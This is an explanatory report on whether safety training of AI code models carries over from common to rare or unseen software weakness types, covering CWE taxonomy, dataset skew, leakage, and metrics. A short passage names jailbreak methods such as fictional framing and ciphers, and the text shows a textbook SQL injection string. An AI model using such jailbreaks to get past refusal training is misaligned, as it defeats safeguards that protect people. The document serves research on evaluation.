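# Generalizing from Common to Rare Failure Types in Safety Training

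## Common and rare categories of failure

Safety training is further training that developers give an AI model to reduce harmful or insecure behavior. It relies mostly on examples of known failures, most of which belong to a few common types. Researchers who study generalization from common to rare failure types test whether this training also reduces failures of types that have few examples, that were deliberately left out of the training, or that nobody had yet described. Much of this research concerns insecure software, because there is a public catalogue of mistakes and testers can often run the code to see whether an attack succeeds.

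Suppose a company trains a code-writing model on thousands of examples of SQL injection. SQL is the usual language for querying databases, and the mistake is to let a user's text become part of the query. *CWE-89*, MITRE's catalogue entry for SQL injection, describes a web program that lists the items a user owns. The program pastes the item name the user typed straight into the query. Typing `name' OR 'a'='a` ends the quoted name early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every item in the table, whoever owns it. The usual fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

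After training, the model writes parameterized queries every time. A customer then asks it for a login page that looks employees up in the company directory. Programs commonly query such directories through LDAP, a protocol with its own query syntax, and pasted text can change an LDAP query much as it changes an SQL one. LDAP injection has its own entry, CWE-90, and examples are scarce. GCVE's *CWE-90* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 167. By comparison, the yearly count of SQL injection reports rose by almost 1,000 between the last two editions of MITRE's ranking of weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*. The repair also differs, because LDAP code usually has to escape the user's text, which means marking characters such as parentheses and asterisks so that the server treats them as ordinary text. If the model has only learned to write SQL placeholders,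 it has not learned how to make this repair.

### The CWE catalogue

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit organization. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes how researchers sorted more than 1,500 reported vulnerabilities into about 290 types, and how their list contributed to the catalogue's first public drafts in 2006.

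A weakness is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product. SQL injection is a weakness, while a flaw in one shop's checkout page that lets an attacker read the customer table is a vulnerability. The definitions in MITRE's *CWE Glossary* also require that a vulnerability be exploitable in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Code can therefore contain a weakness without being vulnerable, for instance when no outsider can reach the faulty line. A related catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual vulnerabilities, and analysts map CVE records to CWE entries. Many of the labels researchers use to train and test their models come from these mappings.

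The current version, CWE 5.0, was released on October 28, 2026. Of its 1,477 entries, 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). Most of the other entries help readers navigate the list. They include "groupings", which MITRE called "categories" until this release. MITRE renamed them because people kept confusing them with classes, one of the levels of the hierarchy. In machine learning, a category is one of the types that a dataset's labels distinguish.

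Weaknesses nest in four levels, from most to least abstract. A pillar describes a mistake without tying it to any place or resource. A class is more specific but still independent of any language or technology. A base is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. A variant is limited to a particular kind of product, often a single language. SQL injection, for example, is a base. It falls under the class CWE-943, which covers data queries in general, and the pillar "Improper Neutralization", which covers input and output that a program fails to make safe. One variant of SQL injection is CWE-564, which covers programs that use Hibernate, a Java database library. MITRE also places LDAP injection under CWE-943, along with a similar mistake in XPath, a language for querying XML documents.

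The hierarchy gives researchers a rough measure of how different two weaknesses are. The measure is very uneven because the ten pillars differ greatly in size, and two weaknesses that share a pillar may have little else in common. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) counts 367 weaknesses under the largest pillar, which covers the handling of resources such as memory, and 14 under "Incorrect Calculation".

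### The long tail

Most weakness types have very few examples. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 6,541 security patches (code changes that repair a vulnerability) from 1,560 open-source projects. Six of the 113 weakness types accounted for almost half of the patches. Researchers call this kind of distribution a long tail. Zhou and colleagues define the head as the most frequent types that together make up 50% of the samples, and the tail as all the other types.

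Larger datasets cover more types but are similarly skewed toward the common ones. CVEfixes, which an automated pipeline builds from public vulnerability records, spans 272 types, most of them with few examples. Kaniewski and colleagues, who reviewed 227 studies, compared it with eleven other datasets and found that many types had only one or two examples. In the datasets drawn from real software, the 25 most frequent types typically accounted for around 80% of all labels, so a model could fail on all the remaining types and still get a respectable overall score. Another 555 types that analysts may use as labels had no examples in any of the twelve datasets. People can build more balanced datasets by hand, but these tend to be small. SecurityEval, for example, has 121 Python samples covering 69 types, with one to six samples per type.

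The vulnerability reports are nearly as lopsided. Each year MITRE ranks weaknesses by how often they turn up and how severe they are. The latest list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, puts cross-site scripting first (an attacker's script ends up in a web page that other people view) and SQL injection second. It draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. The top 25 types received 28,336 mappings from these records, more than 1,100 each on average. The next fifteen received 3,199, about 210 each, according to MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights*. MITRE ranked 571 types in total and left more than 300 catalogued weaknesses unranked that year.

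### Why a rare category may still matter

Failure types in the tail of a dataset may not be rare in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2022 list belonged to the tail of their patch collection.

How people assemble the data is part of the explanation. The common datasets lean heavily towards C and C++, which favors memory errors. Most also split software into single functions, and no single function may reveal a mistake in how two components interact or in a protection mechanism that an attacker can bypass. Kaniewski and colleagues found that none of the 25 most frequent types belonged to the pillars covering such mistakes. Public patches also include only flaws that somebody found, disclosed and fixed.

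Labels also distort the counts. Analysts often choose a vague entry when a report contains little detail, which makes the specific type look rarer than it is. Until 2025, MITRE also folded every mapping into a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*. When it stopped, the new counting method moved stack-based buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory on the program's stack) from unranked to 14th place. Rarity always depends on the level of the hierarchy at which someone counts, so counting specific types separately can also make a general type look rarer. CWE-269, on the management of privileges, had 219 records in the 2025 data and would have had 633 if MITRE had still counted its more specific children with it.

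MITRE's danger score has a bias of its own against rare types. The score for a weakness is

Score = 100 × F × S

where F is the number of records for the weakness, rescaled so that the least frequent type gets 0 and the most frequent gets 1, and S is the average severity of those records, rescaled in the same way. Because the formula multiplies the two, the least frequent types score zero even if every instance is a disaster. MITRE defends this on the ground that a list of dangerous weaknesses should not highlight mistakes that developers are not making. But the records count mistakes that people have found, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. Code-scanning tools catch certain weaknesses readily and miss others.

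MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* provides a separate check by applying the same scoring method to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have actually used.

| Weakness | Rank among all reports | Rank among exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1st | 10th |
| SQL injection | 2nd | outside the top 10 |
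| Operating-system command injection | 9th | 1st |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21st | 4th |
| Authentication bypass by an alternate path | outside the top 25 | 8th |

A training set with the same proportions as the reports would contain many examples of SQL injection and few of missing authentication. By this comparison, the balance should be the opposite. However, the comparison uses only 182 records, and defenders detect some kinds of attack much better than others, so it is not a true ranking of danger either.

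### Rare, held-out and novel categories

A rare category has few examples in the training data. LDAP injection would be rare in most collections. A model that handles it well may have learned from SQL injection examples, or it may have learned from the few LDAP examples it saw.

A held-out category is a type of failure that researchers remove from the training data and use only for testing. It need not be rare in the world. For example, a team could remove every SQL injection example from the safety training data, train on the rest, and then test on SQL injection. The model could not have learned about SQL injection directly from the safety examples, but it has very probably read about it in the ordinary text of its earlier training.

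Novel categories are failure types that were missing from the catalogue, or unknown to the developers, at the time of training. In November 2024 MITRE added CWE-1427, which covers programs that pass untrusted text to a language model without preventing that text from acting as instructions. This category was novel for a code model from 2019, because hardly anyone was building such programs then. But a category can have a new entry without being novel. CWE 5.0 introduced CWE-1461, which covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the synthesized hardware. Every model that finished training before October 2026 predates the entry, but hardware engineers had known and written about the problem for years.

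Success on a rare category is weak evidence about novel ones. Developers can create a held-out test at any time, but to test a truly novel category they have to wait until somebody discovers one, or test an older model on a category discovered after it was trained.

### What safety training involves

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes plenty of insecure code. Developers then train it further. In fine-tuning, they supply requests paired with good responses, which someone has to write or select, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make such responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored by a person, another model, or a program that runs the code and attacks it. Developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This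 requires only a way to tell better answers from worse ones, so nobody has to write or select the right answer.

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers can also use these traces as training data. A training example about SQL injection might show only the request and the repaired code. With a trace, it would also explain where the user's text comes from, how an attacker could abuse it and why the repair works. Developers hope the model will learn these reasons along with the repair.

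The same methods train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around this training, perhaps by having a fictional character make the request or by writing it in a cipher. As a further safeguard, many developers run a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and also learns from labeled examples. Researchers sort both jailbreaks and harmful content into types, though they have no single agreed catalogue, and again some types have far more examples than others.

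### A general habit or surface features

Training adjusts a model until it does well on the examples, but more than one rule can produce good results on them. The model might learn a general rule, such as never letting outside text act as a command, or a narrow one, such as writing placeholders whenever the code contains SQL. Ten thousand SQL examples fit both rules equally well. A developer can therefore tell which rule the model learned from the request for LDAP code, where only the general rule applies, but not from a high score on more SQL examples.

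There is a decent case for expecting the model to learn the general rule. It has probably already encountered LDAP injection in manuals and security forums, and may be able to explain it when asked. Safety training would then only have to make the model apply this information while writing code, and that behavior could carry over to many weaknesses at once. Reasoning traces strengthen this case because the same reason applies to both the SQL and LDAP repairs.

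However, the model isn't rewarded on the SQL examples for learning anything beyond SQL. A rule specific to SQL is enough to handle them, and the surface features it depends on (certain keywords and library calls) appear in every example. Poor performance on rare types is consistent with models learning such narrow rules. Zhou and colleagues found that a leading classifier named the weakness correctly in 88.5% of patches of a common type but only 11.1% of patches of a rare one, although naming a weakness is a different task from avoiding it.

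Training could also generalize partially, depending on how similar the rare failure is to the common one. LDAP injection closely resembles SQL injection because in both, untrusted input is treated as part of a query. Missing authentication is a different kind of error, in which the programmer has forgotten to check who is making a request. A model that had learned to keep data separate from commands would improve on the LDAP task but not on the authentication task. Improvement on both would suggest that it had learned something broader, such as a habit of considering how an attacker might abuse the code it writes.

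A model might consider possible attacks on every program it writes and still escape the wrong characters in an LDAP query, because it has seen too few correct examples. So when a model fails on a rare type, it may have learned too narrow a lesson from the common types, which more varied training could help correct. Or it may not know the fix, in which case it probably needs examples of the rare type itself.

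## How a test on held-out categories is built and scored

A test on held-out categories starts with a taxonomy, which determines what researchers remove from the training data. They then need to score three models on the removed items: the model before safety training, a model trained without the held-out category, and a model trained with it.

### Choosing the categories

The result depends heavily on the taxonomy, because a category counts as unseen whenever no training example has its label. Two researchers could both truthfully report a result on "unseen CWEs" from tests of very different difficulty. If one removes only CWE-564, the Hibernate variant of SQL injection, all the other SQL injection examples stay in the training data and the model has very little generalizing to do. The test is much harder if the other removes the whole class CWE-943, which includes SQL, LDAP and XPath injection.

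Wrong labels weaken the test further. A filter that deletes CWE-89 examples will miss an SQL injection example labeled with another number. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) compared the labels in public datasets of vulnerable code with current records in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The labels matched for 75% of the samples in PrimeVul, 71% in BigVul and only 43% in DiverseVul. The mismatches were largely due to outdated or missing labels in the datasets.

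The NVD's labels are also unreliable. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, used a language model to relabel about 245,000 vulnerability descriptions that already had an NVD label. The two labels matched 73.1% of the time, or 84.5% if a parent entry and its child count as a match. Mosievskiy, who is not a specialist in the taxonomy, then read 100 of the disagreements and judged the model's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's clearly better in three.

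The NVD often used a broad parent entry where a specific one would fit. For example, many out-of-bounds writes are labeled CWE-119, which covers memory-buffer errors in general. Holding out this category therefore requires either removing the CWE-119 examples from training as well or rereading them one by one. When examples have several labels, the safest rule is to drop any training example with at least one label in the held-out set.

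### Removing one category, a cluster or everything after a date

The simplest design trains a model with one category left out, then repeats this for each of the others. With 50 categories, this takes 50 training runs, plus one that includes every category. Comparing the runs shows what a category's own examples contribute when all the other categories remain. But this is an unusually easy test, because the model has trained on every similar category, while a new kind of mistake may not resemble anything in the training data.

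Leaving out a whole cluster of related categories is a harder test than leaving out one category. Statisticians developed this method for data that come in groups, such as patients from the same hospital. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) describes building the model on all but one cluster, testing it on the remaining one and repeating this for each cluster. Leaving out single observations would give too optimistic an estimate, because each one resembles others from its cluster that stay in the training data. Leaving out a single weakness creates much the same problem when its siblings stay in the training data. Materials scientists face this problem too, since they want models that work on materials unlike the known ones. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) credits Meredig and colleagues with a cluster-based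 test for this.

For code, *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler et al., 2026) sorted weaknesses by hand into an injection cluster and a memory-safety cluster, then trained on one and tested on the other. Jailbreak researchers can instead group attacks by source, and researchers who study harmful content sometimes take training and test categories from separate taxonomies.

Cluster tests have their own problems. Someone has to decide where the clusters lie, and *On the Interaction Effects Between Prediction and Clustering* (2018) points out that each wrongly assigned item may end up on the wrong side of the split. Removing a cluster also removes a lot of data, so a model might do badly simply because it had fewer examples to learn from. Researchers can check this with another run that removes the same number of examples at random from all categories.

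Some tests split the data by date instead of by category. *VulEval* (2024) uses patches from before March 21, 2018 for training, those from then until July 21, 2022 for validation (choosing settings), and later ones for testing. This resembles real use, where developers train a model on past code and apply it to new code. However, a date split doesn't hold out any category. SQL injection, for example, appears both before and after the cutoff, so most of the test consists of new instances of old types. Only types that first appear after the cutoff are absent from training, and there may be few of those. A model can therefore have a good average on a date split and still fail completely on new categories.

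Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, grouped the functions by CWE type, sorted each group by date, and assigned the oldest 80% to training, the next 10% to validation and the newest 10% to testing. This prevents a rare type from ending up almost entirely on one side, which can happen with a random or purely chronological split. The method suits the study of rare categories but cannot test unseen ones, because it deliberately puts examples of every type into the training data. The cutoff date also varies between types, so a training example of one type may be newer than a test example of another.

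### Leakage from related categories

A model may still learn about a category from other examples after that category's own examples are removed. Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024), in *From Generalist to Specialist*, measured how much a model can learn about one weakness from another. They trained a small code model as a separate detector for each of five common weakness types, using vulnerable functions of that type and an equal number of safe functions. They then ran each detector on a test set with 1,488 vulnerable functions of many types and 29,559 safe ones.

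Two of the types were out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the block it set aside. The table shows how many of each the detectors caught.

| Detector trained on | Out-of-bounds reads caught (of 150) | Out-of-bounds writes caught (of 132) | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds reads | 137 (91%) | 52 (39%) | 15% |
| Out-of-bounds writes | 94 (63%) | 120 (91%) | 26% |
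| Memory-buffer errors in general | 37 (25%) | 46 (35%) | 16% |
| Improper input validation | 60 (40%) | 44 (33%) | 13% |
| Use after free | 27 (18%) | 13 or fewer | 15% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others, because a detector that flagged functions at random would flag vulnerable and safe functions at the same rate. The detector for writes caught 63% of the reads, but it also raised a false alarm on 26% of safe functions, so the transfer is real but smaller than it first looks. Some transfer makes sense because `value = buffer[index]` reads from memory and `buffer[index] = 'A'` writes to it, and in both cases the programmer should have checked the index first.

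Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The detector for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, did hardly better than chance on reads and no better than chance on writes. All of these are memory errors, so belonging to the same broad family didn't guarantee any transfer.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from bad labels. Part of the training data came from DiverseVul, whose labels often differ from the NVD's, so the detector for writes may have been trained on some reads mislabeled as writes. The label "improper input validation" is especially doubtful, because analysts use it as a catch-all and its examples could easily include memory errors.

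Whether transfer between siblings counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out whether training on writes also helps with reads, this transfer is the effect to measure. But if the purpose is to predict performance on a type with no close relatives, leaving the siblings in the training data will make the estimate too high.

### Leakage from copies and earlier training

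Programmers often copy code, so the same function often appears several times in a dataset. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul also appeared in the training data, as did 18.9% of those in CVEfixes. The figure for DiverseVul was 3.3%, even though its creators had already removed duplicates, because their software treated copies with different spacing as different functions.

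Using one dataset for training and another for testing can still leave copies of test samples in the training data. Li, Bui and colleagues found that 69.8% of the samples in PrimeVul were also in DiverseVul. Copies are especially damaging to a held-out test when their labels differ. If a function is labeled CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) in one dataset and CWE-119 in another, removing CWE-787 from the training data leaves the second copy in.

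Researchers usually strip out spacing and then delete exact matches. This misses copies with renamed variables and near copies, such as several similar repairs in one patch. Random splits also cause what Ding and colleagues call "time travel", where a model trains on later code and is tested on earlier code. For example, the training data could include the repaired version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set. Keeping each patch entirely on one side of the split prevents this.

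Earlier training is much harder to address because researchers who start from an existing language model cannot undo it. Li, Qi and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting a second test set of 25,536 functions from patches dated October 2023 to October 2024. Most of their 18 models had finished their initial training by then, although GPT-5 Mini has a listed cutoff of June 2024. Using recent test items makes it unlikely that a model has memorized the particular functions, but it doesn't remove the model's general knowledge of the weakness.

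That knowledge can affect a held-out score even if the safety examples contain nothing about the category. *RESCUE* (2025) describes a system that looks up security guidance before writing code, and reports separate scores for weakness types that the guidance doesn't cover. It suggests that the system could still help with these types partly because guidance on one weakness may activate the model's existing knowledge of another. If safety training works in the same way, a good held-out score gives little reason to expect success on a weakness that nobody had written about. One check is to mention the specific weakness in the original model's prompt. A large rise in its score would show that it had already learned the fix.

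### The share of the gain that remains

A held-out score means little without the model's starting point. For one category, let b be the score before safety training, h the score when researchers leave the category out of training, and f the score when they include it. The share of the gain retained is

Retained gain = (h − b) / (f − b)

This report introduces the ratio to compare experiments; it is not an established metric. The ratio is 0 if training on the other categories had no effect on the held-out category, and 1 if it helped as much as training that also included the held-out category's own examples.

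Suppose a model writes secure code on 60% of the SQL injection tasks before safety training and on 92% after training that includes SQL injection. After training that leaves out SQL injection, it scores 62%. A report that the model writes secure code 62% of the time "on a weakness it never saw in safety training" would be accurate, but it would omit that the model scored 60% before the training. The ratio of the improvement without SQL examples to the improvement with them is (62 − 60) / (92 − 60) = 2/32, or about 6%, so almost all of the improvement depended on those examples.

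The ratio is unreliable when f is close to b, because it divides by a very small number. With b at 90, f at 91 and h at 92, the retained gain would be 200%, although on a test of 100 items these scores differ by only one or two answers. If f is lower than b, the score fell even with the category's own examples in training, so there is no gain to retain. A negative ratio is meaningful if f is well above b, since it shows that training on the other categories made the model worse on this one. This could happen if the model learned to apply the SQL fix where it doesn't belong.

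The ratio can be very imprecise even when it is well behaved. With 100 test items, a score of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 71%. Even if b and f were known exactly, the retained gain could lie anywhere from about −24% to 34%. Testing all three models on the same items and repeating the training runs would both help. The two trained models should also have training sets of the same size, or the one with the larger set will have an unfair advantage. Researchers can calculate the ratio only for a category they can include in training, so they can't calculate it in advance for a novel one.

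### Precision, recall and F1

The scores in the ratio could be simple percentages of correct answers. For a detector or a guard model, however, accuracy can be badly misleading. In a dataset where 6% of the functions are vulnerable, a program that calls everything safe is 94% accurate. Researchers therefore count the true positives (TP, vulnerable functions that the detector flags), the false positives (FP, safe functions that it flags) and the false negatives (FN, vulnerable functions that it misses). From these they calculate

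Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

The detector for out-of-bounds writes from Al Atiiq and colleagues shows how much these numbers depend on the test. On a test with 132 functions containing out-of-bounds writes and 132 safe ones, it caught 120 of the vulnerable functions and raised 24 false alarms, for a precision of 83%, a recall of 91% and an F1 of 0.87. On the full test set, precision fell to 8.5%, recall to 48% and F1 to 0.14. Recall fell because most of the vulnerable functions had other types of vulnerability. Precision fell mainly because the full set had about 20 safe functions for every vulnerable one, which gave the detector many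 more chances to raise a false alarm.

A change in the proportion of vulnerable items can therefore look like a failure to generalize. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained detectors on older datasets and tested them on code from 200 Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onward. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 out of 100. But only 263 of the 13,326 functions were vulnerable, so flagging every function would have scored 3.9.

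How much of the drop reflected a real loss of performance varied between detectors. LineVul had an F1 of 60 when Lu and Lagaisse trained and tested it on Devign, where 46% of functions are vulnerable. If its recall and rate of false alarms had stayed the same on the new test, the smaller share of vulnerable functions alone would have lowered its F1 to about 8. It scored 3.9. When trained on BigVul, LineVul had an F1 of 91 on that dataset, and the same calculation gives about 88 on the new test. It scored 6.9, so nearly all of the BigVul version's drop was a real loss of performance. The change of projects may have contributed to that loss, as well as the change of date.

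Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of recall and the share of safe functions the detector correctly passes, so the proportion of vulnerable functions doesn't affect it. Li, Qi and colleagues found that the average balanced accuracy of five small code models fell from 74.4% on older test data to 68.5% on their newer set.

### Micro and macro averages

After scoring each category, researchers have to combine the results. They can pool all the items so that each item counts equally (a micro average), or take the mean of the category scores so that each category does (a macro average).

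Suppose a test has one category of 900 items, on which the model is 95% accurate, and ten categories of 10 items each, on which it is 50% accurate. The model gets 855 items right in the large category and 50 in the small ones. The micro average is 905/1,000, or 90.5%. The macro average is (95 + 10 × 50) / 11, or 54.1%. If it got every item in the small categories wrong, the micro average would still be 85.5%.

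The classifier that Mosievskiy trained is a real case of this. It reads the description of a vulnerability and picks one of 205 CWE types. On 27,780 test descriptions it was right 87.4% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.607. Performance varied enormously between types:

| F1 for the type | Number of types | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 64 | about 22,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 104 | about 5,500 |
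| Below 0.3 | 32 | about 278 |

These bands add up to 200 types, which leaves five unaccounted for. The 32 worst types make up about 1% of the test samples, so perfect answers on all of them could have raised overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The macro average also distinguishes better between models. A much simpler program using the words and word pairs in each description reached 84.9% accuracy, just 2.5 points lower, but its macro F1 was 0.452.

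All 205 types appeared in the training data, so the result applies to rare categories, not held-out ones. The test was also easier than real use because Mosievskiy kept only descriptions to which the NVD and the relabeling model gave the same label.

Macro averages have weaknesses too. They depend on how finely the taxonomy divides categories, since splitting one category into five gives it five times the weight. They are also noisy, because a category with three test items counts as much as one with 3,000. In Mosievskiy's results, almost all the types with very low scores had fewer than ten test samples, so a single mistake could change a type's score a lot.

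Neither kind of average shows how well training generalizes if it mixes held-out categories with familiar ones. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) tests a new training method on "unseen" weakness types, with 110 types in the training data and 40 in the test. After training with this method, one model's code had 27 vulnerabilities across all 40 types, compared with 50 after ordinary fine-tuning. If some of the 40 were also among the 110, improvement on those could account for part or all of the difference. Separate totals for seen and unseen types, as in *RESCUE*, make such a result easier to interpret.

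### How little a small category reveals

Suppose a model gets 9 out of 10 items right in a held-out category. Its true success rate could be far from 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range when there are few items. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

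For 9 out of 10, this gives about 60% to 98%, and for 90 out of 100, about 83% to 94%. A model that scores 9 out of 10 on one category and 7 out of 10 on another may well be equally good at both.

Perfect scores are just as uncertain. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that remains plausible. With no failures in 50 trials, the true rate could still be about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes around 300 trials without a failure.

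Most held-out tests are much smaller than that. *DeepGuard* (2026), which trains code models on nine weakness types, tests generalization on 12 scenarios covering four other types, an average of three per type. Generating many programs for each scenario would measure the model's performance on those 12 more precisely, but not its performance in other situations where the same weaknesses could arise. For their benchmark of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list, Li, Bui and colleagues aimed for 50 vulnerable functions per type. Where they couldn't find enough real ones, they had language models write more and checked them by hand. This makes the samples larger, but the artificial examples may be more typical of the weakness than real code.

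The number of categories matters as well as the number of items. A test on four held-out categories with 1,000 items each can measure performance on those four very precisely, but it provides only four cases for predicting performance on a fifth. Statisticians therefore estimate uncertainty in clustered data by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations, as *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* notes. Even if training helped with all ten held-out categories in a test, by the 3/n rule it could still fail to help with up to about 30% of other categories. This bound assumes the ten were a random sample, but researchers usually choose categories that have plenty of data.

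### Unseen categories and severity

Developers would also like to know how often a model will meet a type that its training data didn't include. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives a simple estimate. If a sample contains N items, and N₁ categories appear in it exactly once, then the probability that the next item belongs to an unseen category is approximately

N₁ / N

If we removed one item from the sample, its category would be missing only if that item was the category's sole member, which is true of N₁ items. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reports and 12 weakness types appear just once. Removing a report would leave its type missing in 12 of 1,000 cases, so about 1.2% of future reports should concern types that aren't in the collection.

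The estimate assumes that future items come from the same source in the same proportions. For example, it would not have predicted the attacks on programs built around language models. It also relies on analysts to recognize new types. If they file a new type under the nearest existing label, N₁ will be too low.

At 1.2% of cases, unseen types barely affect the overall failure rate. Suppose that a model fails on 8% of familiar cases and 38% of unseen ones, as in the SQL example. Its overall failure rate is then about 8.4%. But failures differ in how much damage they do, and a developer can take this into account by adding up, over all the categories,

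share of cases × failure rate × average cost of a failure

If a failure on an unseen type did 20 times as much damage as one on a familiar type, the unseen types would account for more than half of the expected damage. Unlike MITRE's danger score, this calculation can give a rare type a lot of weight. The damage figures are hard to choose, because there is no record of damage for a type that nobody has seen. A developer can only try a range of assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes.

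The shares of cases may not stay fixed either, since attackers look for the kinds of cases a model gets wrong and then use them more often. That is a reason to look at a model's worst category as well as its average. With small categories, though, the worst score is often due to chance. If a model's true success rate were 80% in each of 30 categories, with ten test items each, there would be a 63% chance that at least one category scored 50% or lower.

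## Detecting vulnerabilities of rare or unseen types

A vulnerability detector reads a piece of code, usually a single function, and labels it vulnerable or safe. Many detectors also identify the type of weakness by its CWE number, which helps a programmer decide how to fix it.

A detector can correctly call a function vulnerable but misidentify the weakness. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, examined 6,560 responses from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about vulnerable functions. The model called the function vulnerable in 5,527 of them (84%) but gave the labeled CWE number in only 1,907 (29%). In 14% of those 1,907, the explanation described the wrong cause. The labels are imperfect too, since 7.5% of the responses with a mismatched CWE number described the right cause. A detector's score on rare types therefore depends heavily on whether researchers grade the verdict,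 the type or the cause.

Some functions also don't contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable. Li, Yu and colleagues describe a Linux driver that calls a helper function and uses the result without checking it. The helper can return a null pointer, which points to nothing, when memory runs out, but this is only clear from the code of another function further down the call chain. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, consistently labeled the driver function safe when given only that function, but found the mistake when the prompt also included the helper's code.

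### From code patterns to program states

Many detectors are classifiers that learn which features of code tend to go with the label "vulnerable". These features can be superficial, such as variable names. Reasoning detectors write out how the program's state changes as it runs, for example which values a variable can hold or which memory the program has already released.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, discuss a faulty loop from an image library that shows the difference. The loop releases rows of memory one by one, counting down with a variable `u`, and should stop when `u` drops below zero. But `u` is an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative. After zero it wraps to a very large number, and the program accesses memory far outside the array. The loop looks like ordinary clean-up code, and a reader has to follow the value of `u` to see the mistake. A detector that had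 learned to follow values could plausibly find types of mistakes missing from its training data. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee this, though, as the wrong explanations from DeepSeek-R1 show.

An early experiment found that classifiers mostly transfer poorly between types. For *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues sorted the labeled examples in BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions, into five groups with similar root causes:

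| Group | Example of a mistake | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Writing past the end of a buffer | 37,291 |
| Resource error | Releasing the same memory twice | 33,748 |
| Privilege escalation | Leaving out a permission check | 32,749 |
| Input validation error | Putting a user's text into an SQL query | 25,514 |
| Value error | Letting a number overflow | 15,126 |

For each of several model designs, they trained one detector per group and tested it on all five groups. F1 was usually much lower on the other groups than on the detector's own. Chance could explain some of this difference, but not a large drop. In another dataset, retraining a model with a different random seed changed its predictions on about a third of test functions, but F1 typically moved by only about three points. The test was also harsh, because each detector was trained on only one group. Training on four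 groups and testing on the fifth would have given the models more varied examples.

LineVul was the exception, with detectors that did much better across groups. On value errors, the detectors trained on other groups even beat the one trained on value errors. That group had the fewest examples, so having more data may have helped more than having relevant data. A less encouraging explanation is that LineVul learned features that distinguish vulnerable functions in BigVul regardless of type. That would also help explain why LineVul did so badly on the newer code that Lu and Lagaisse collected when it was trained on BigVul.

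### Held-out types in VulnLLM-R

Nie and colleagues tested whether training on reasoning helps a model detect unseen types of vulnerabilities. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, and collected about 13,000 training samples in Python, C and C++, roughly half of them vulnerable. Some samples came from real projects and others from Juliet, a US government collection of artificial test programs. They filtered out samples with wrong labels or too little context, and removed overlaps of 20 or more consecutive tokens (words or fragments of code) between the training and test sets.

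Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then each wrote eight reasoning traces for every sample. Nie and colleagues kept the shortest trace that reached the correct answer and discarded those too long for the small model to process. For samples where every attempt failed, they looked at the typical errors and wrote 73 hints for the larger models, covering 19 weakness types. One hint was to check that a divisor cannot be zero. A second round with these hints produced about 30% more usable training data. The hints did not appear in the final training examples, so the small model had to learn to reach the answer without them.

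DeepSeek-R1 also condensed the traces, removing repeated checks and irrelevant details. The small model trained first on the full traces and then on the summaries. The filter checked only the final answer, so some remaining traces may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

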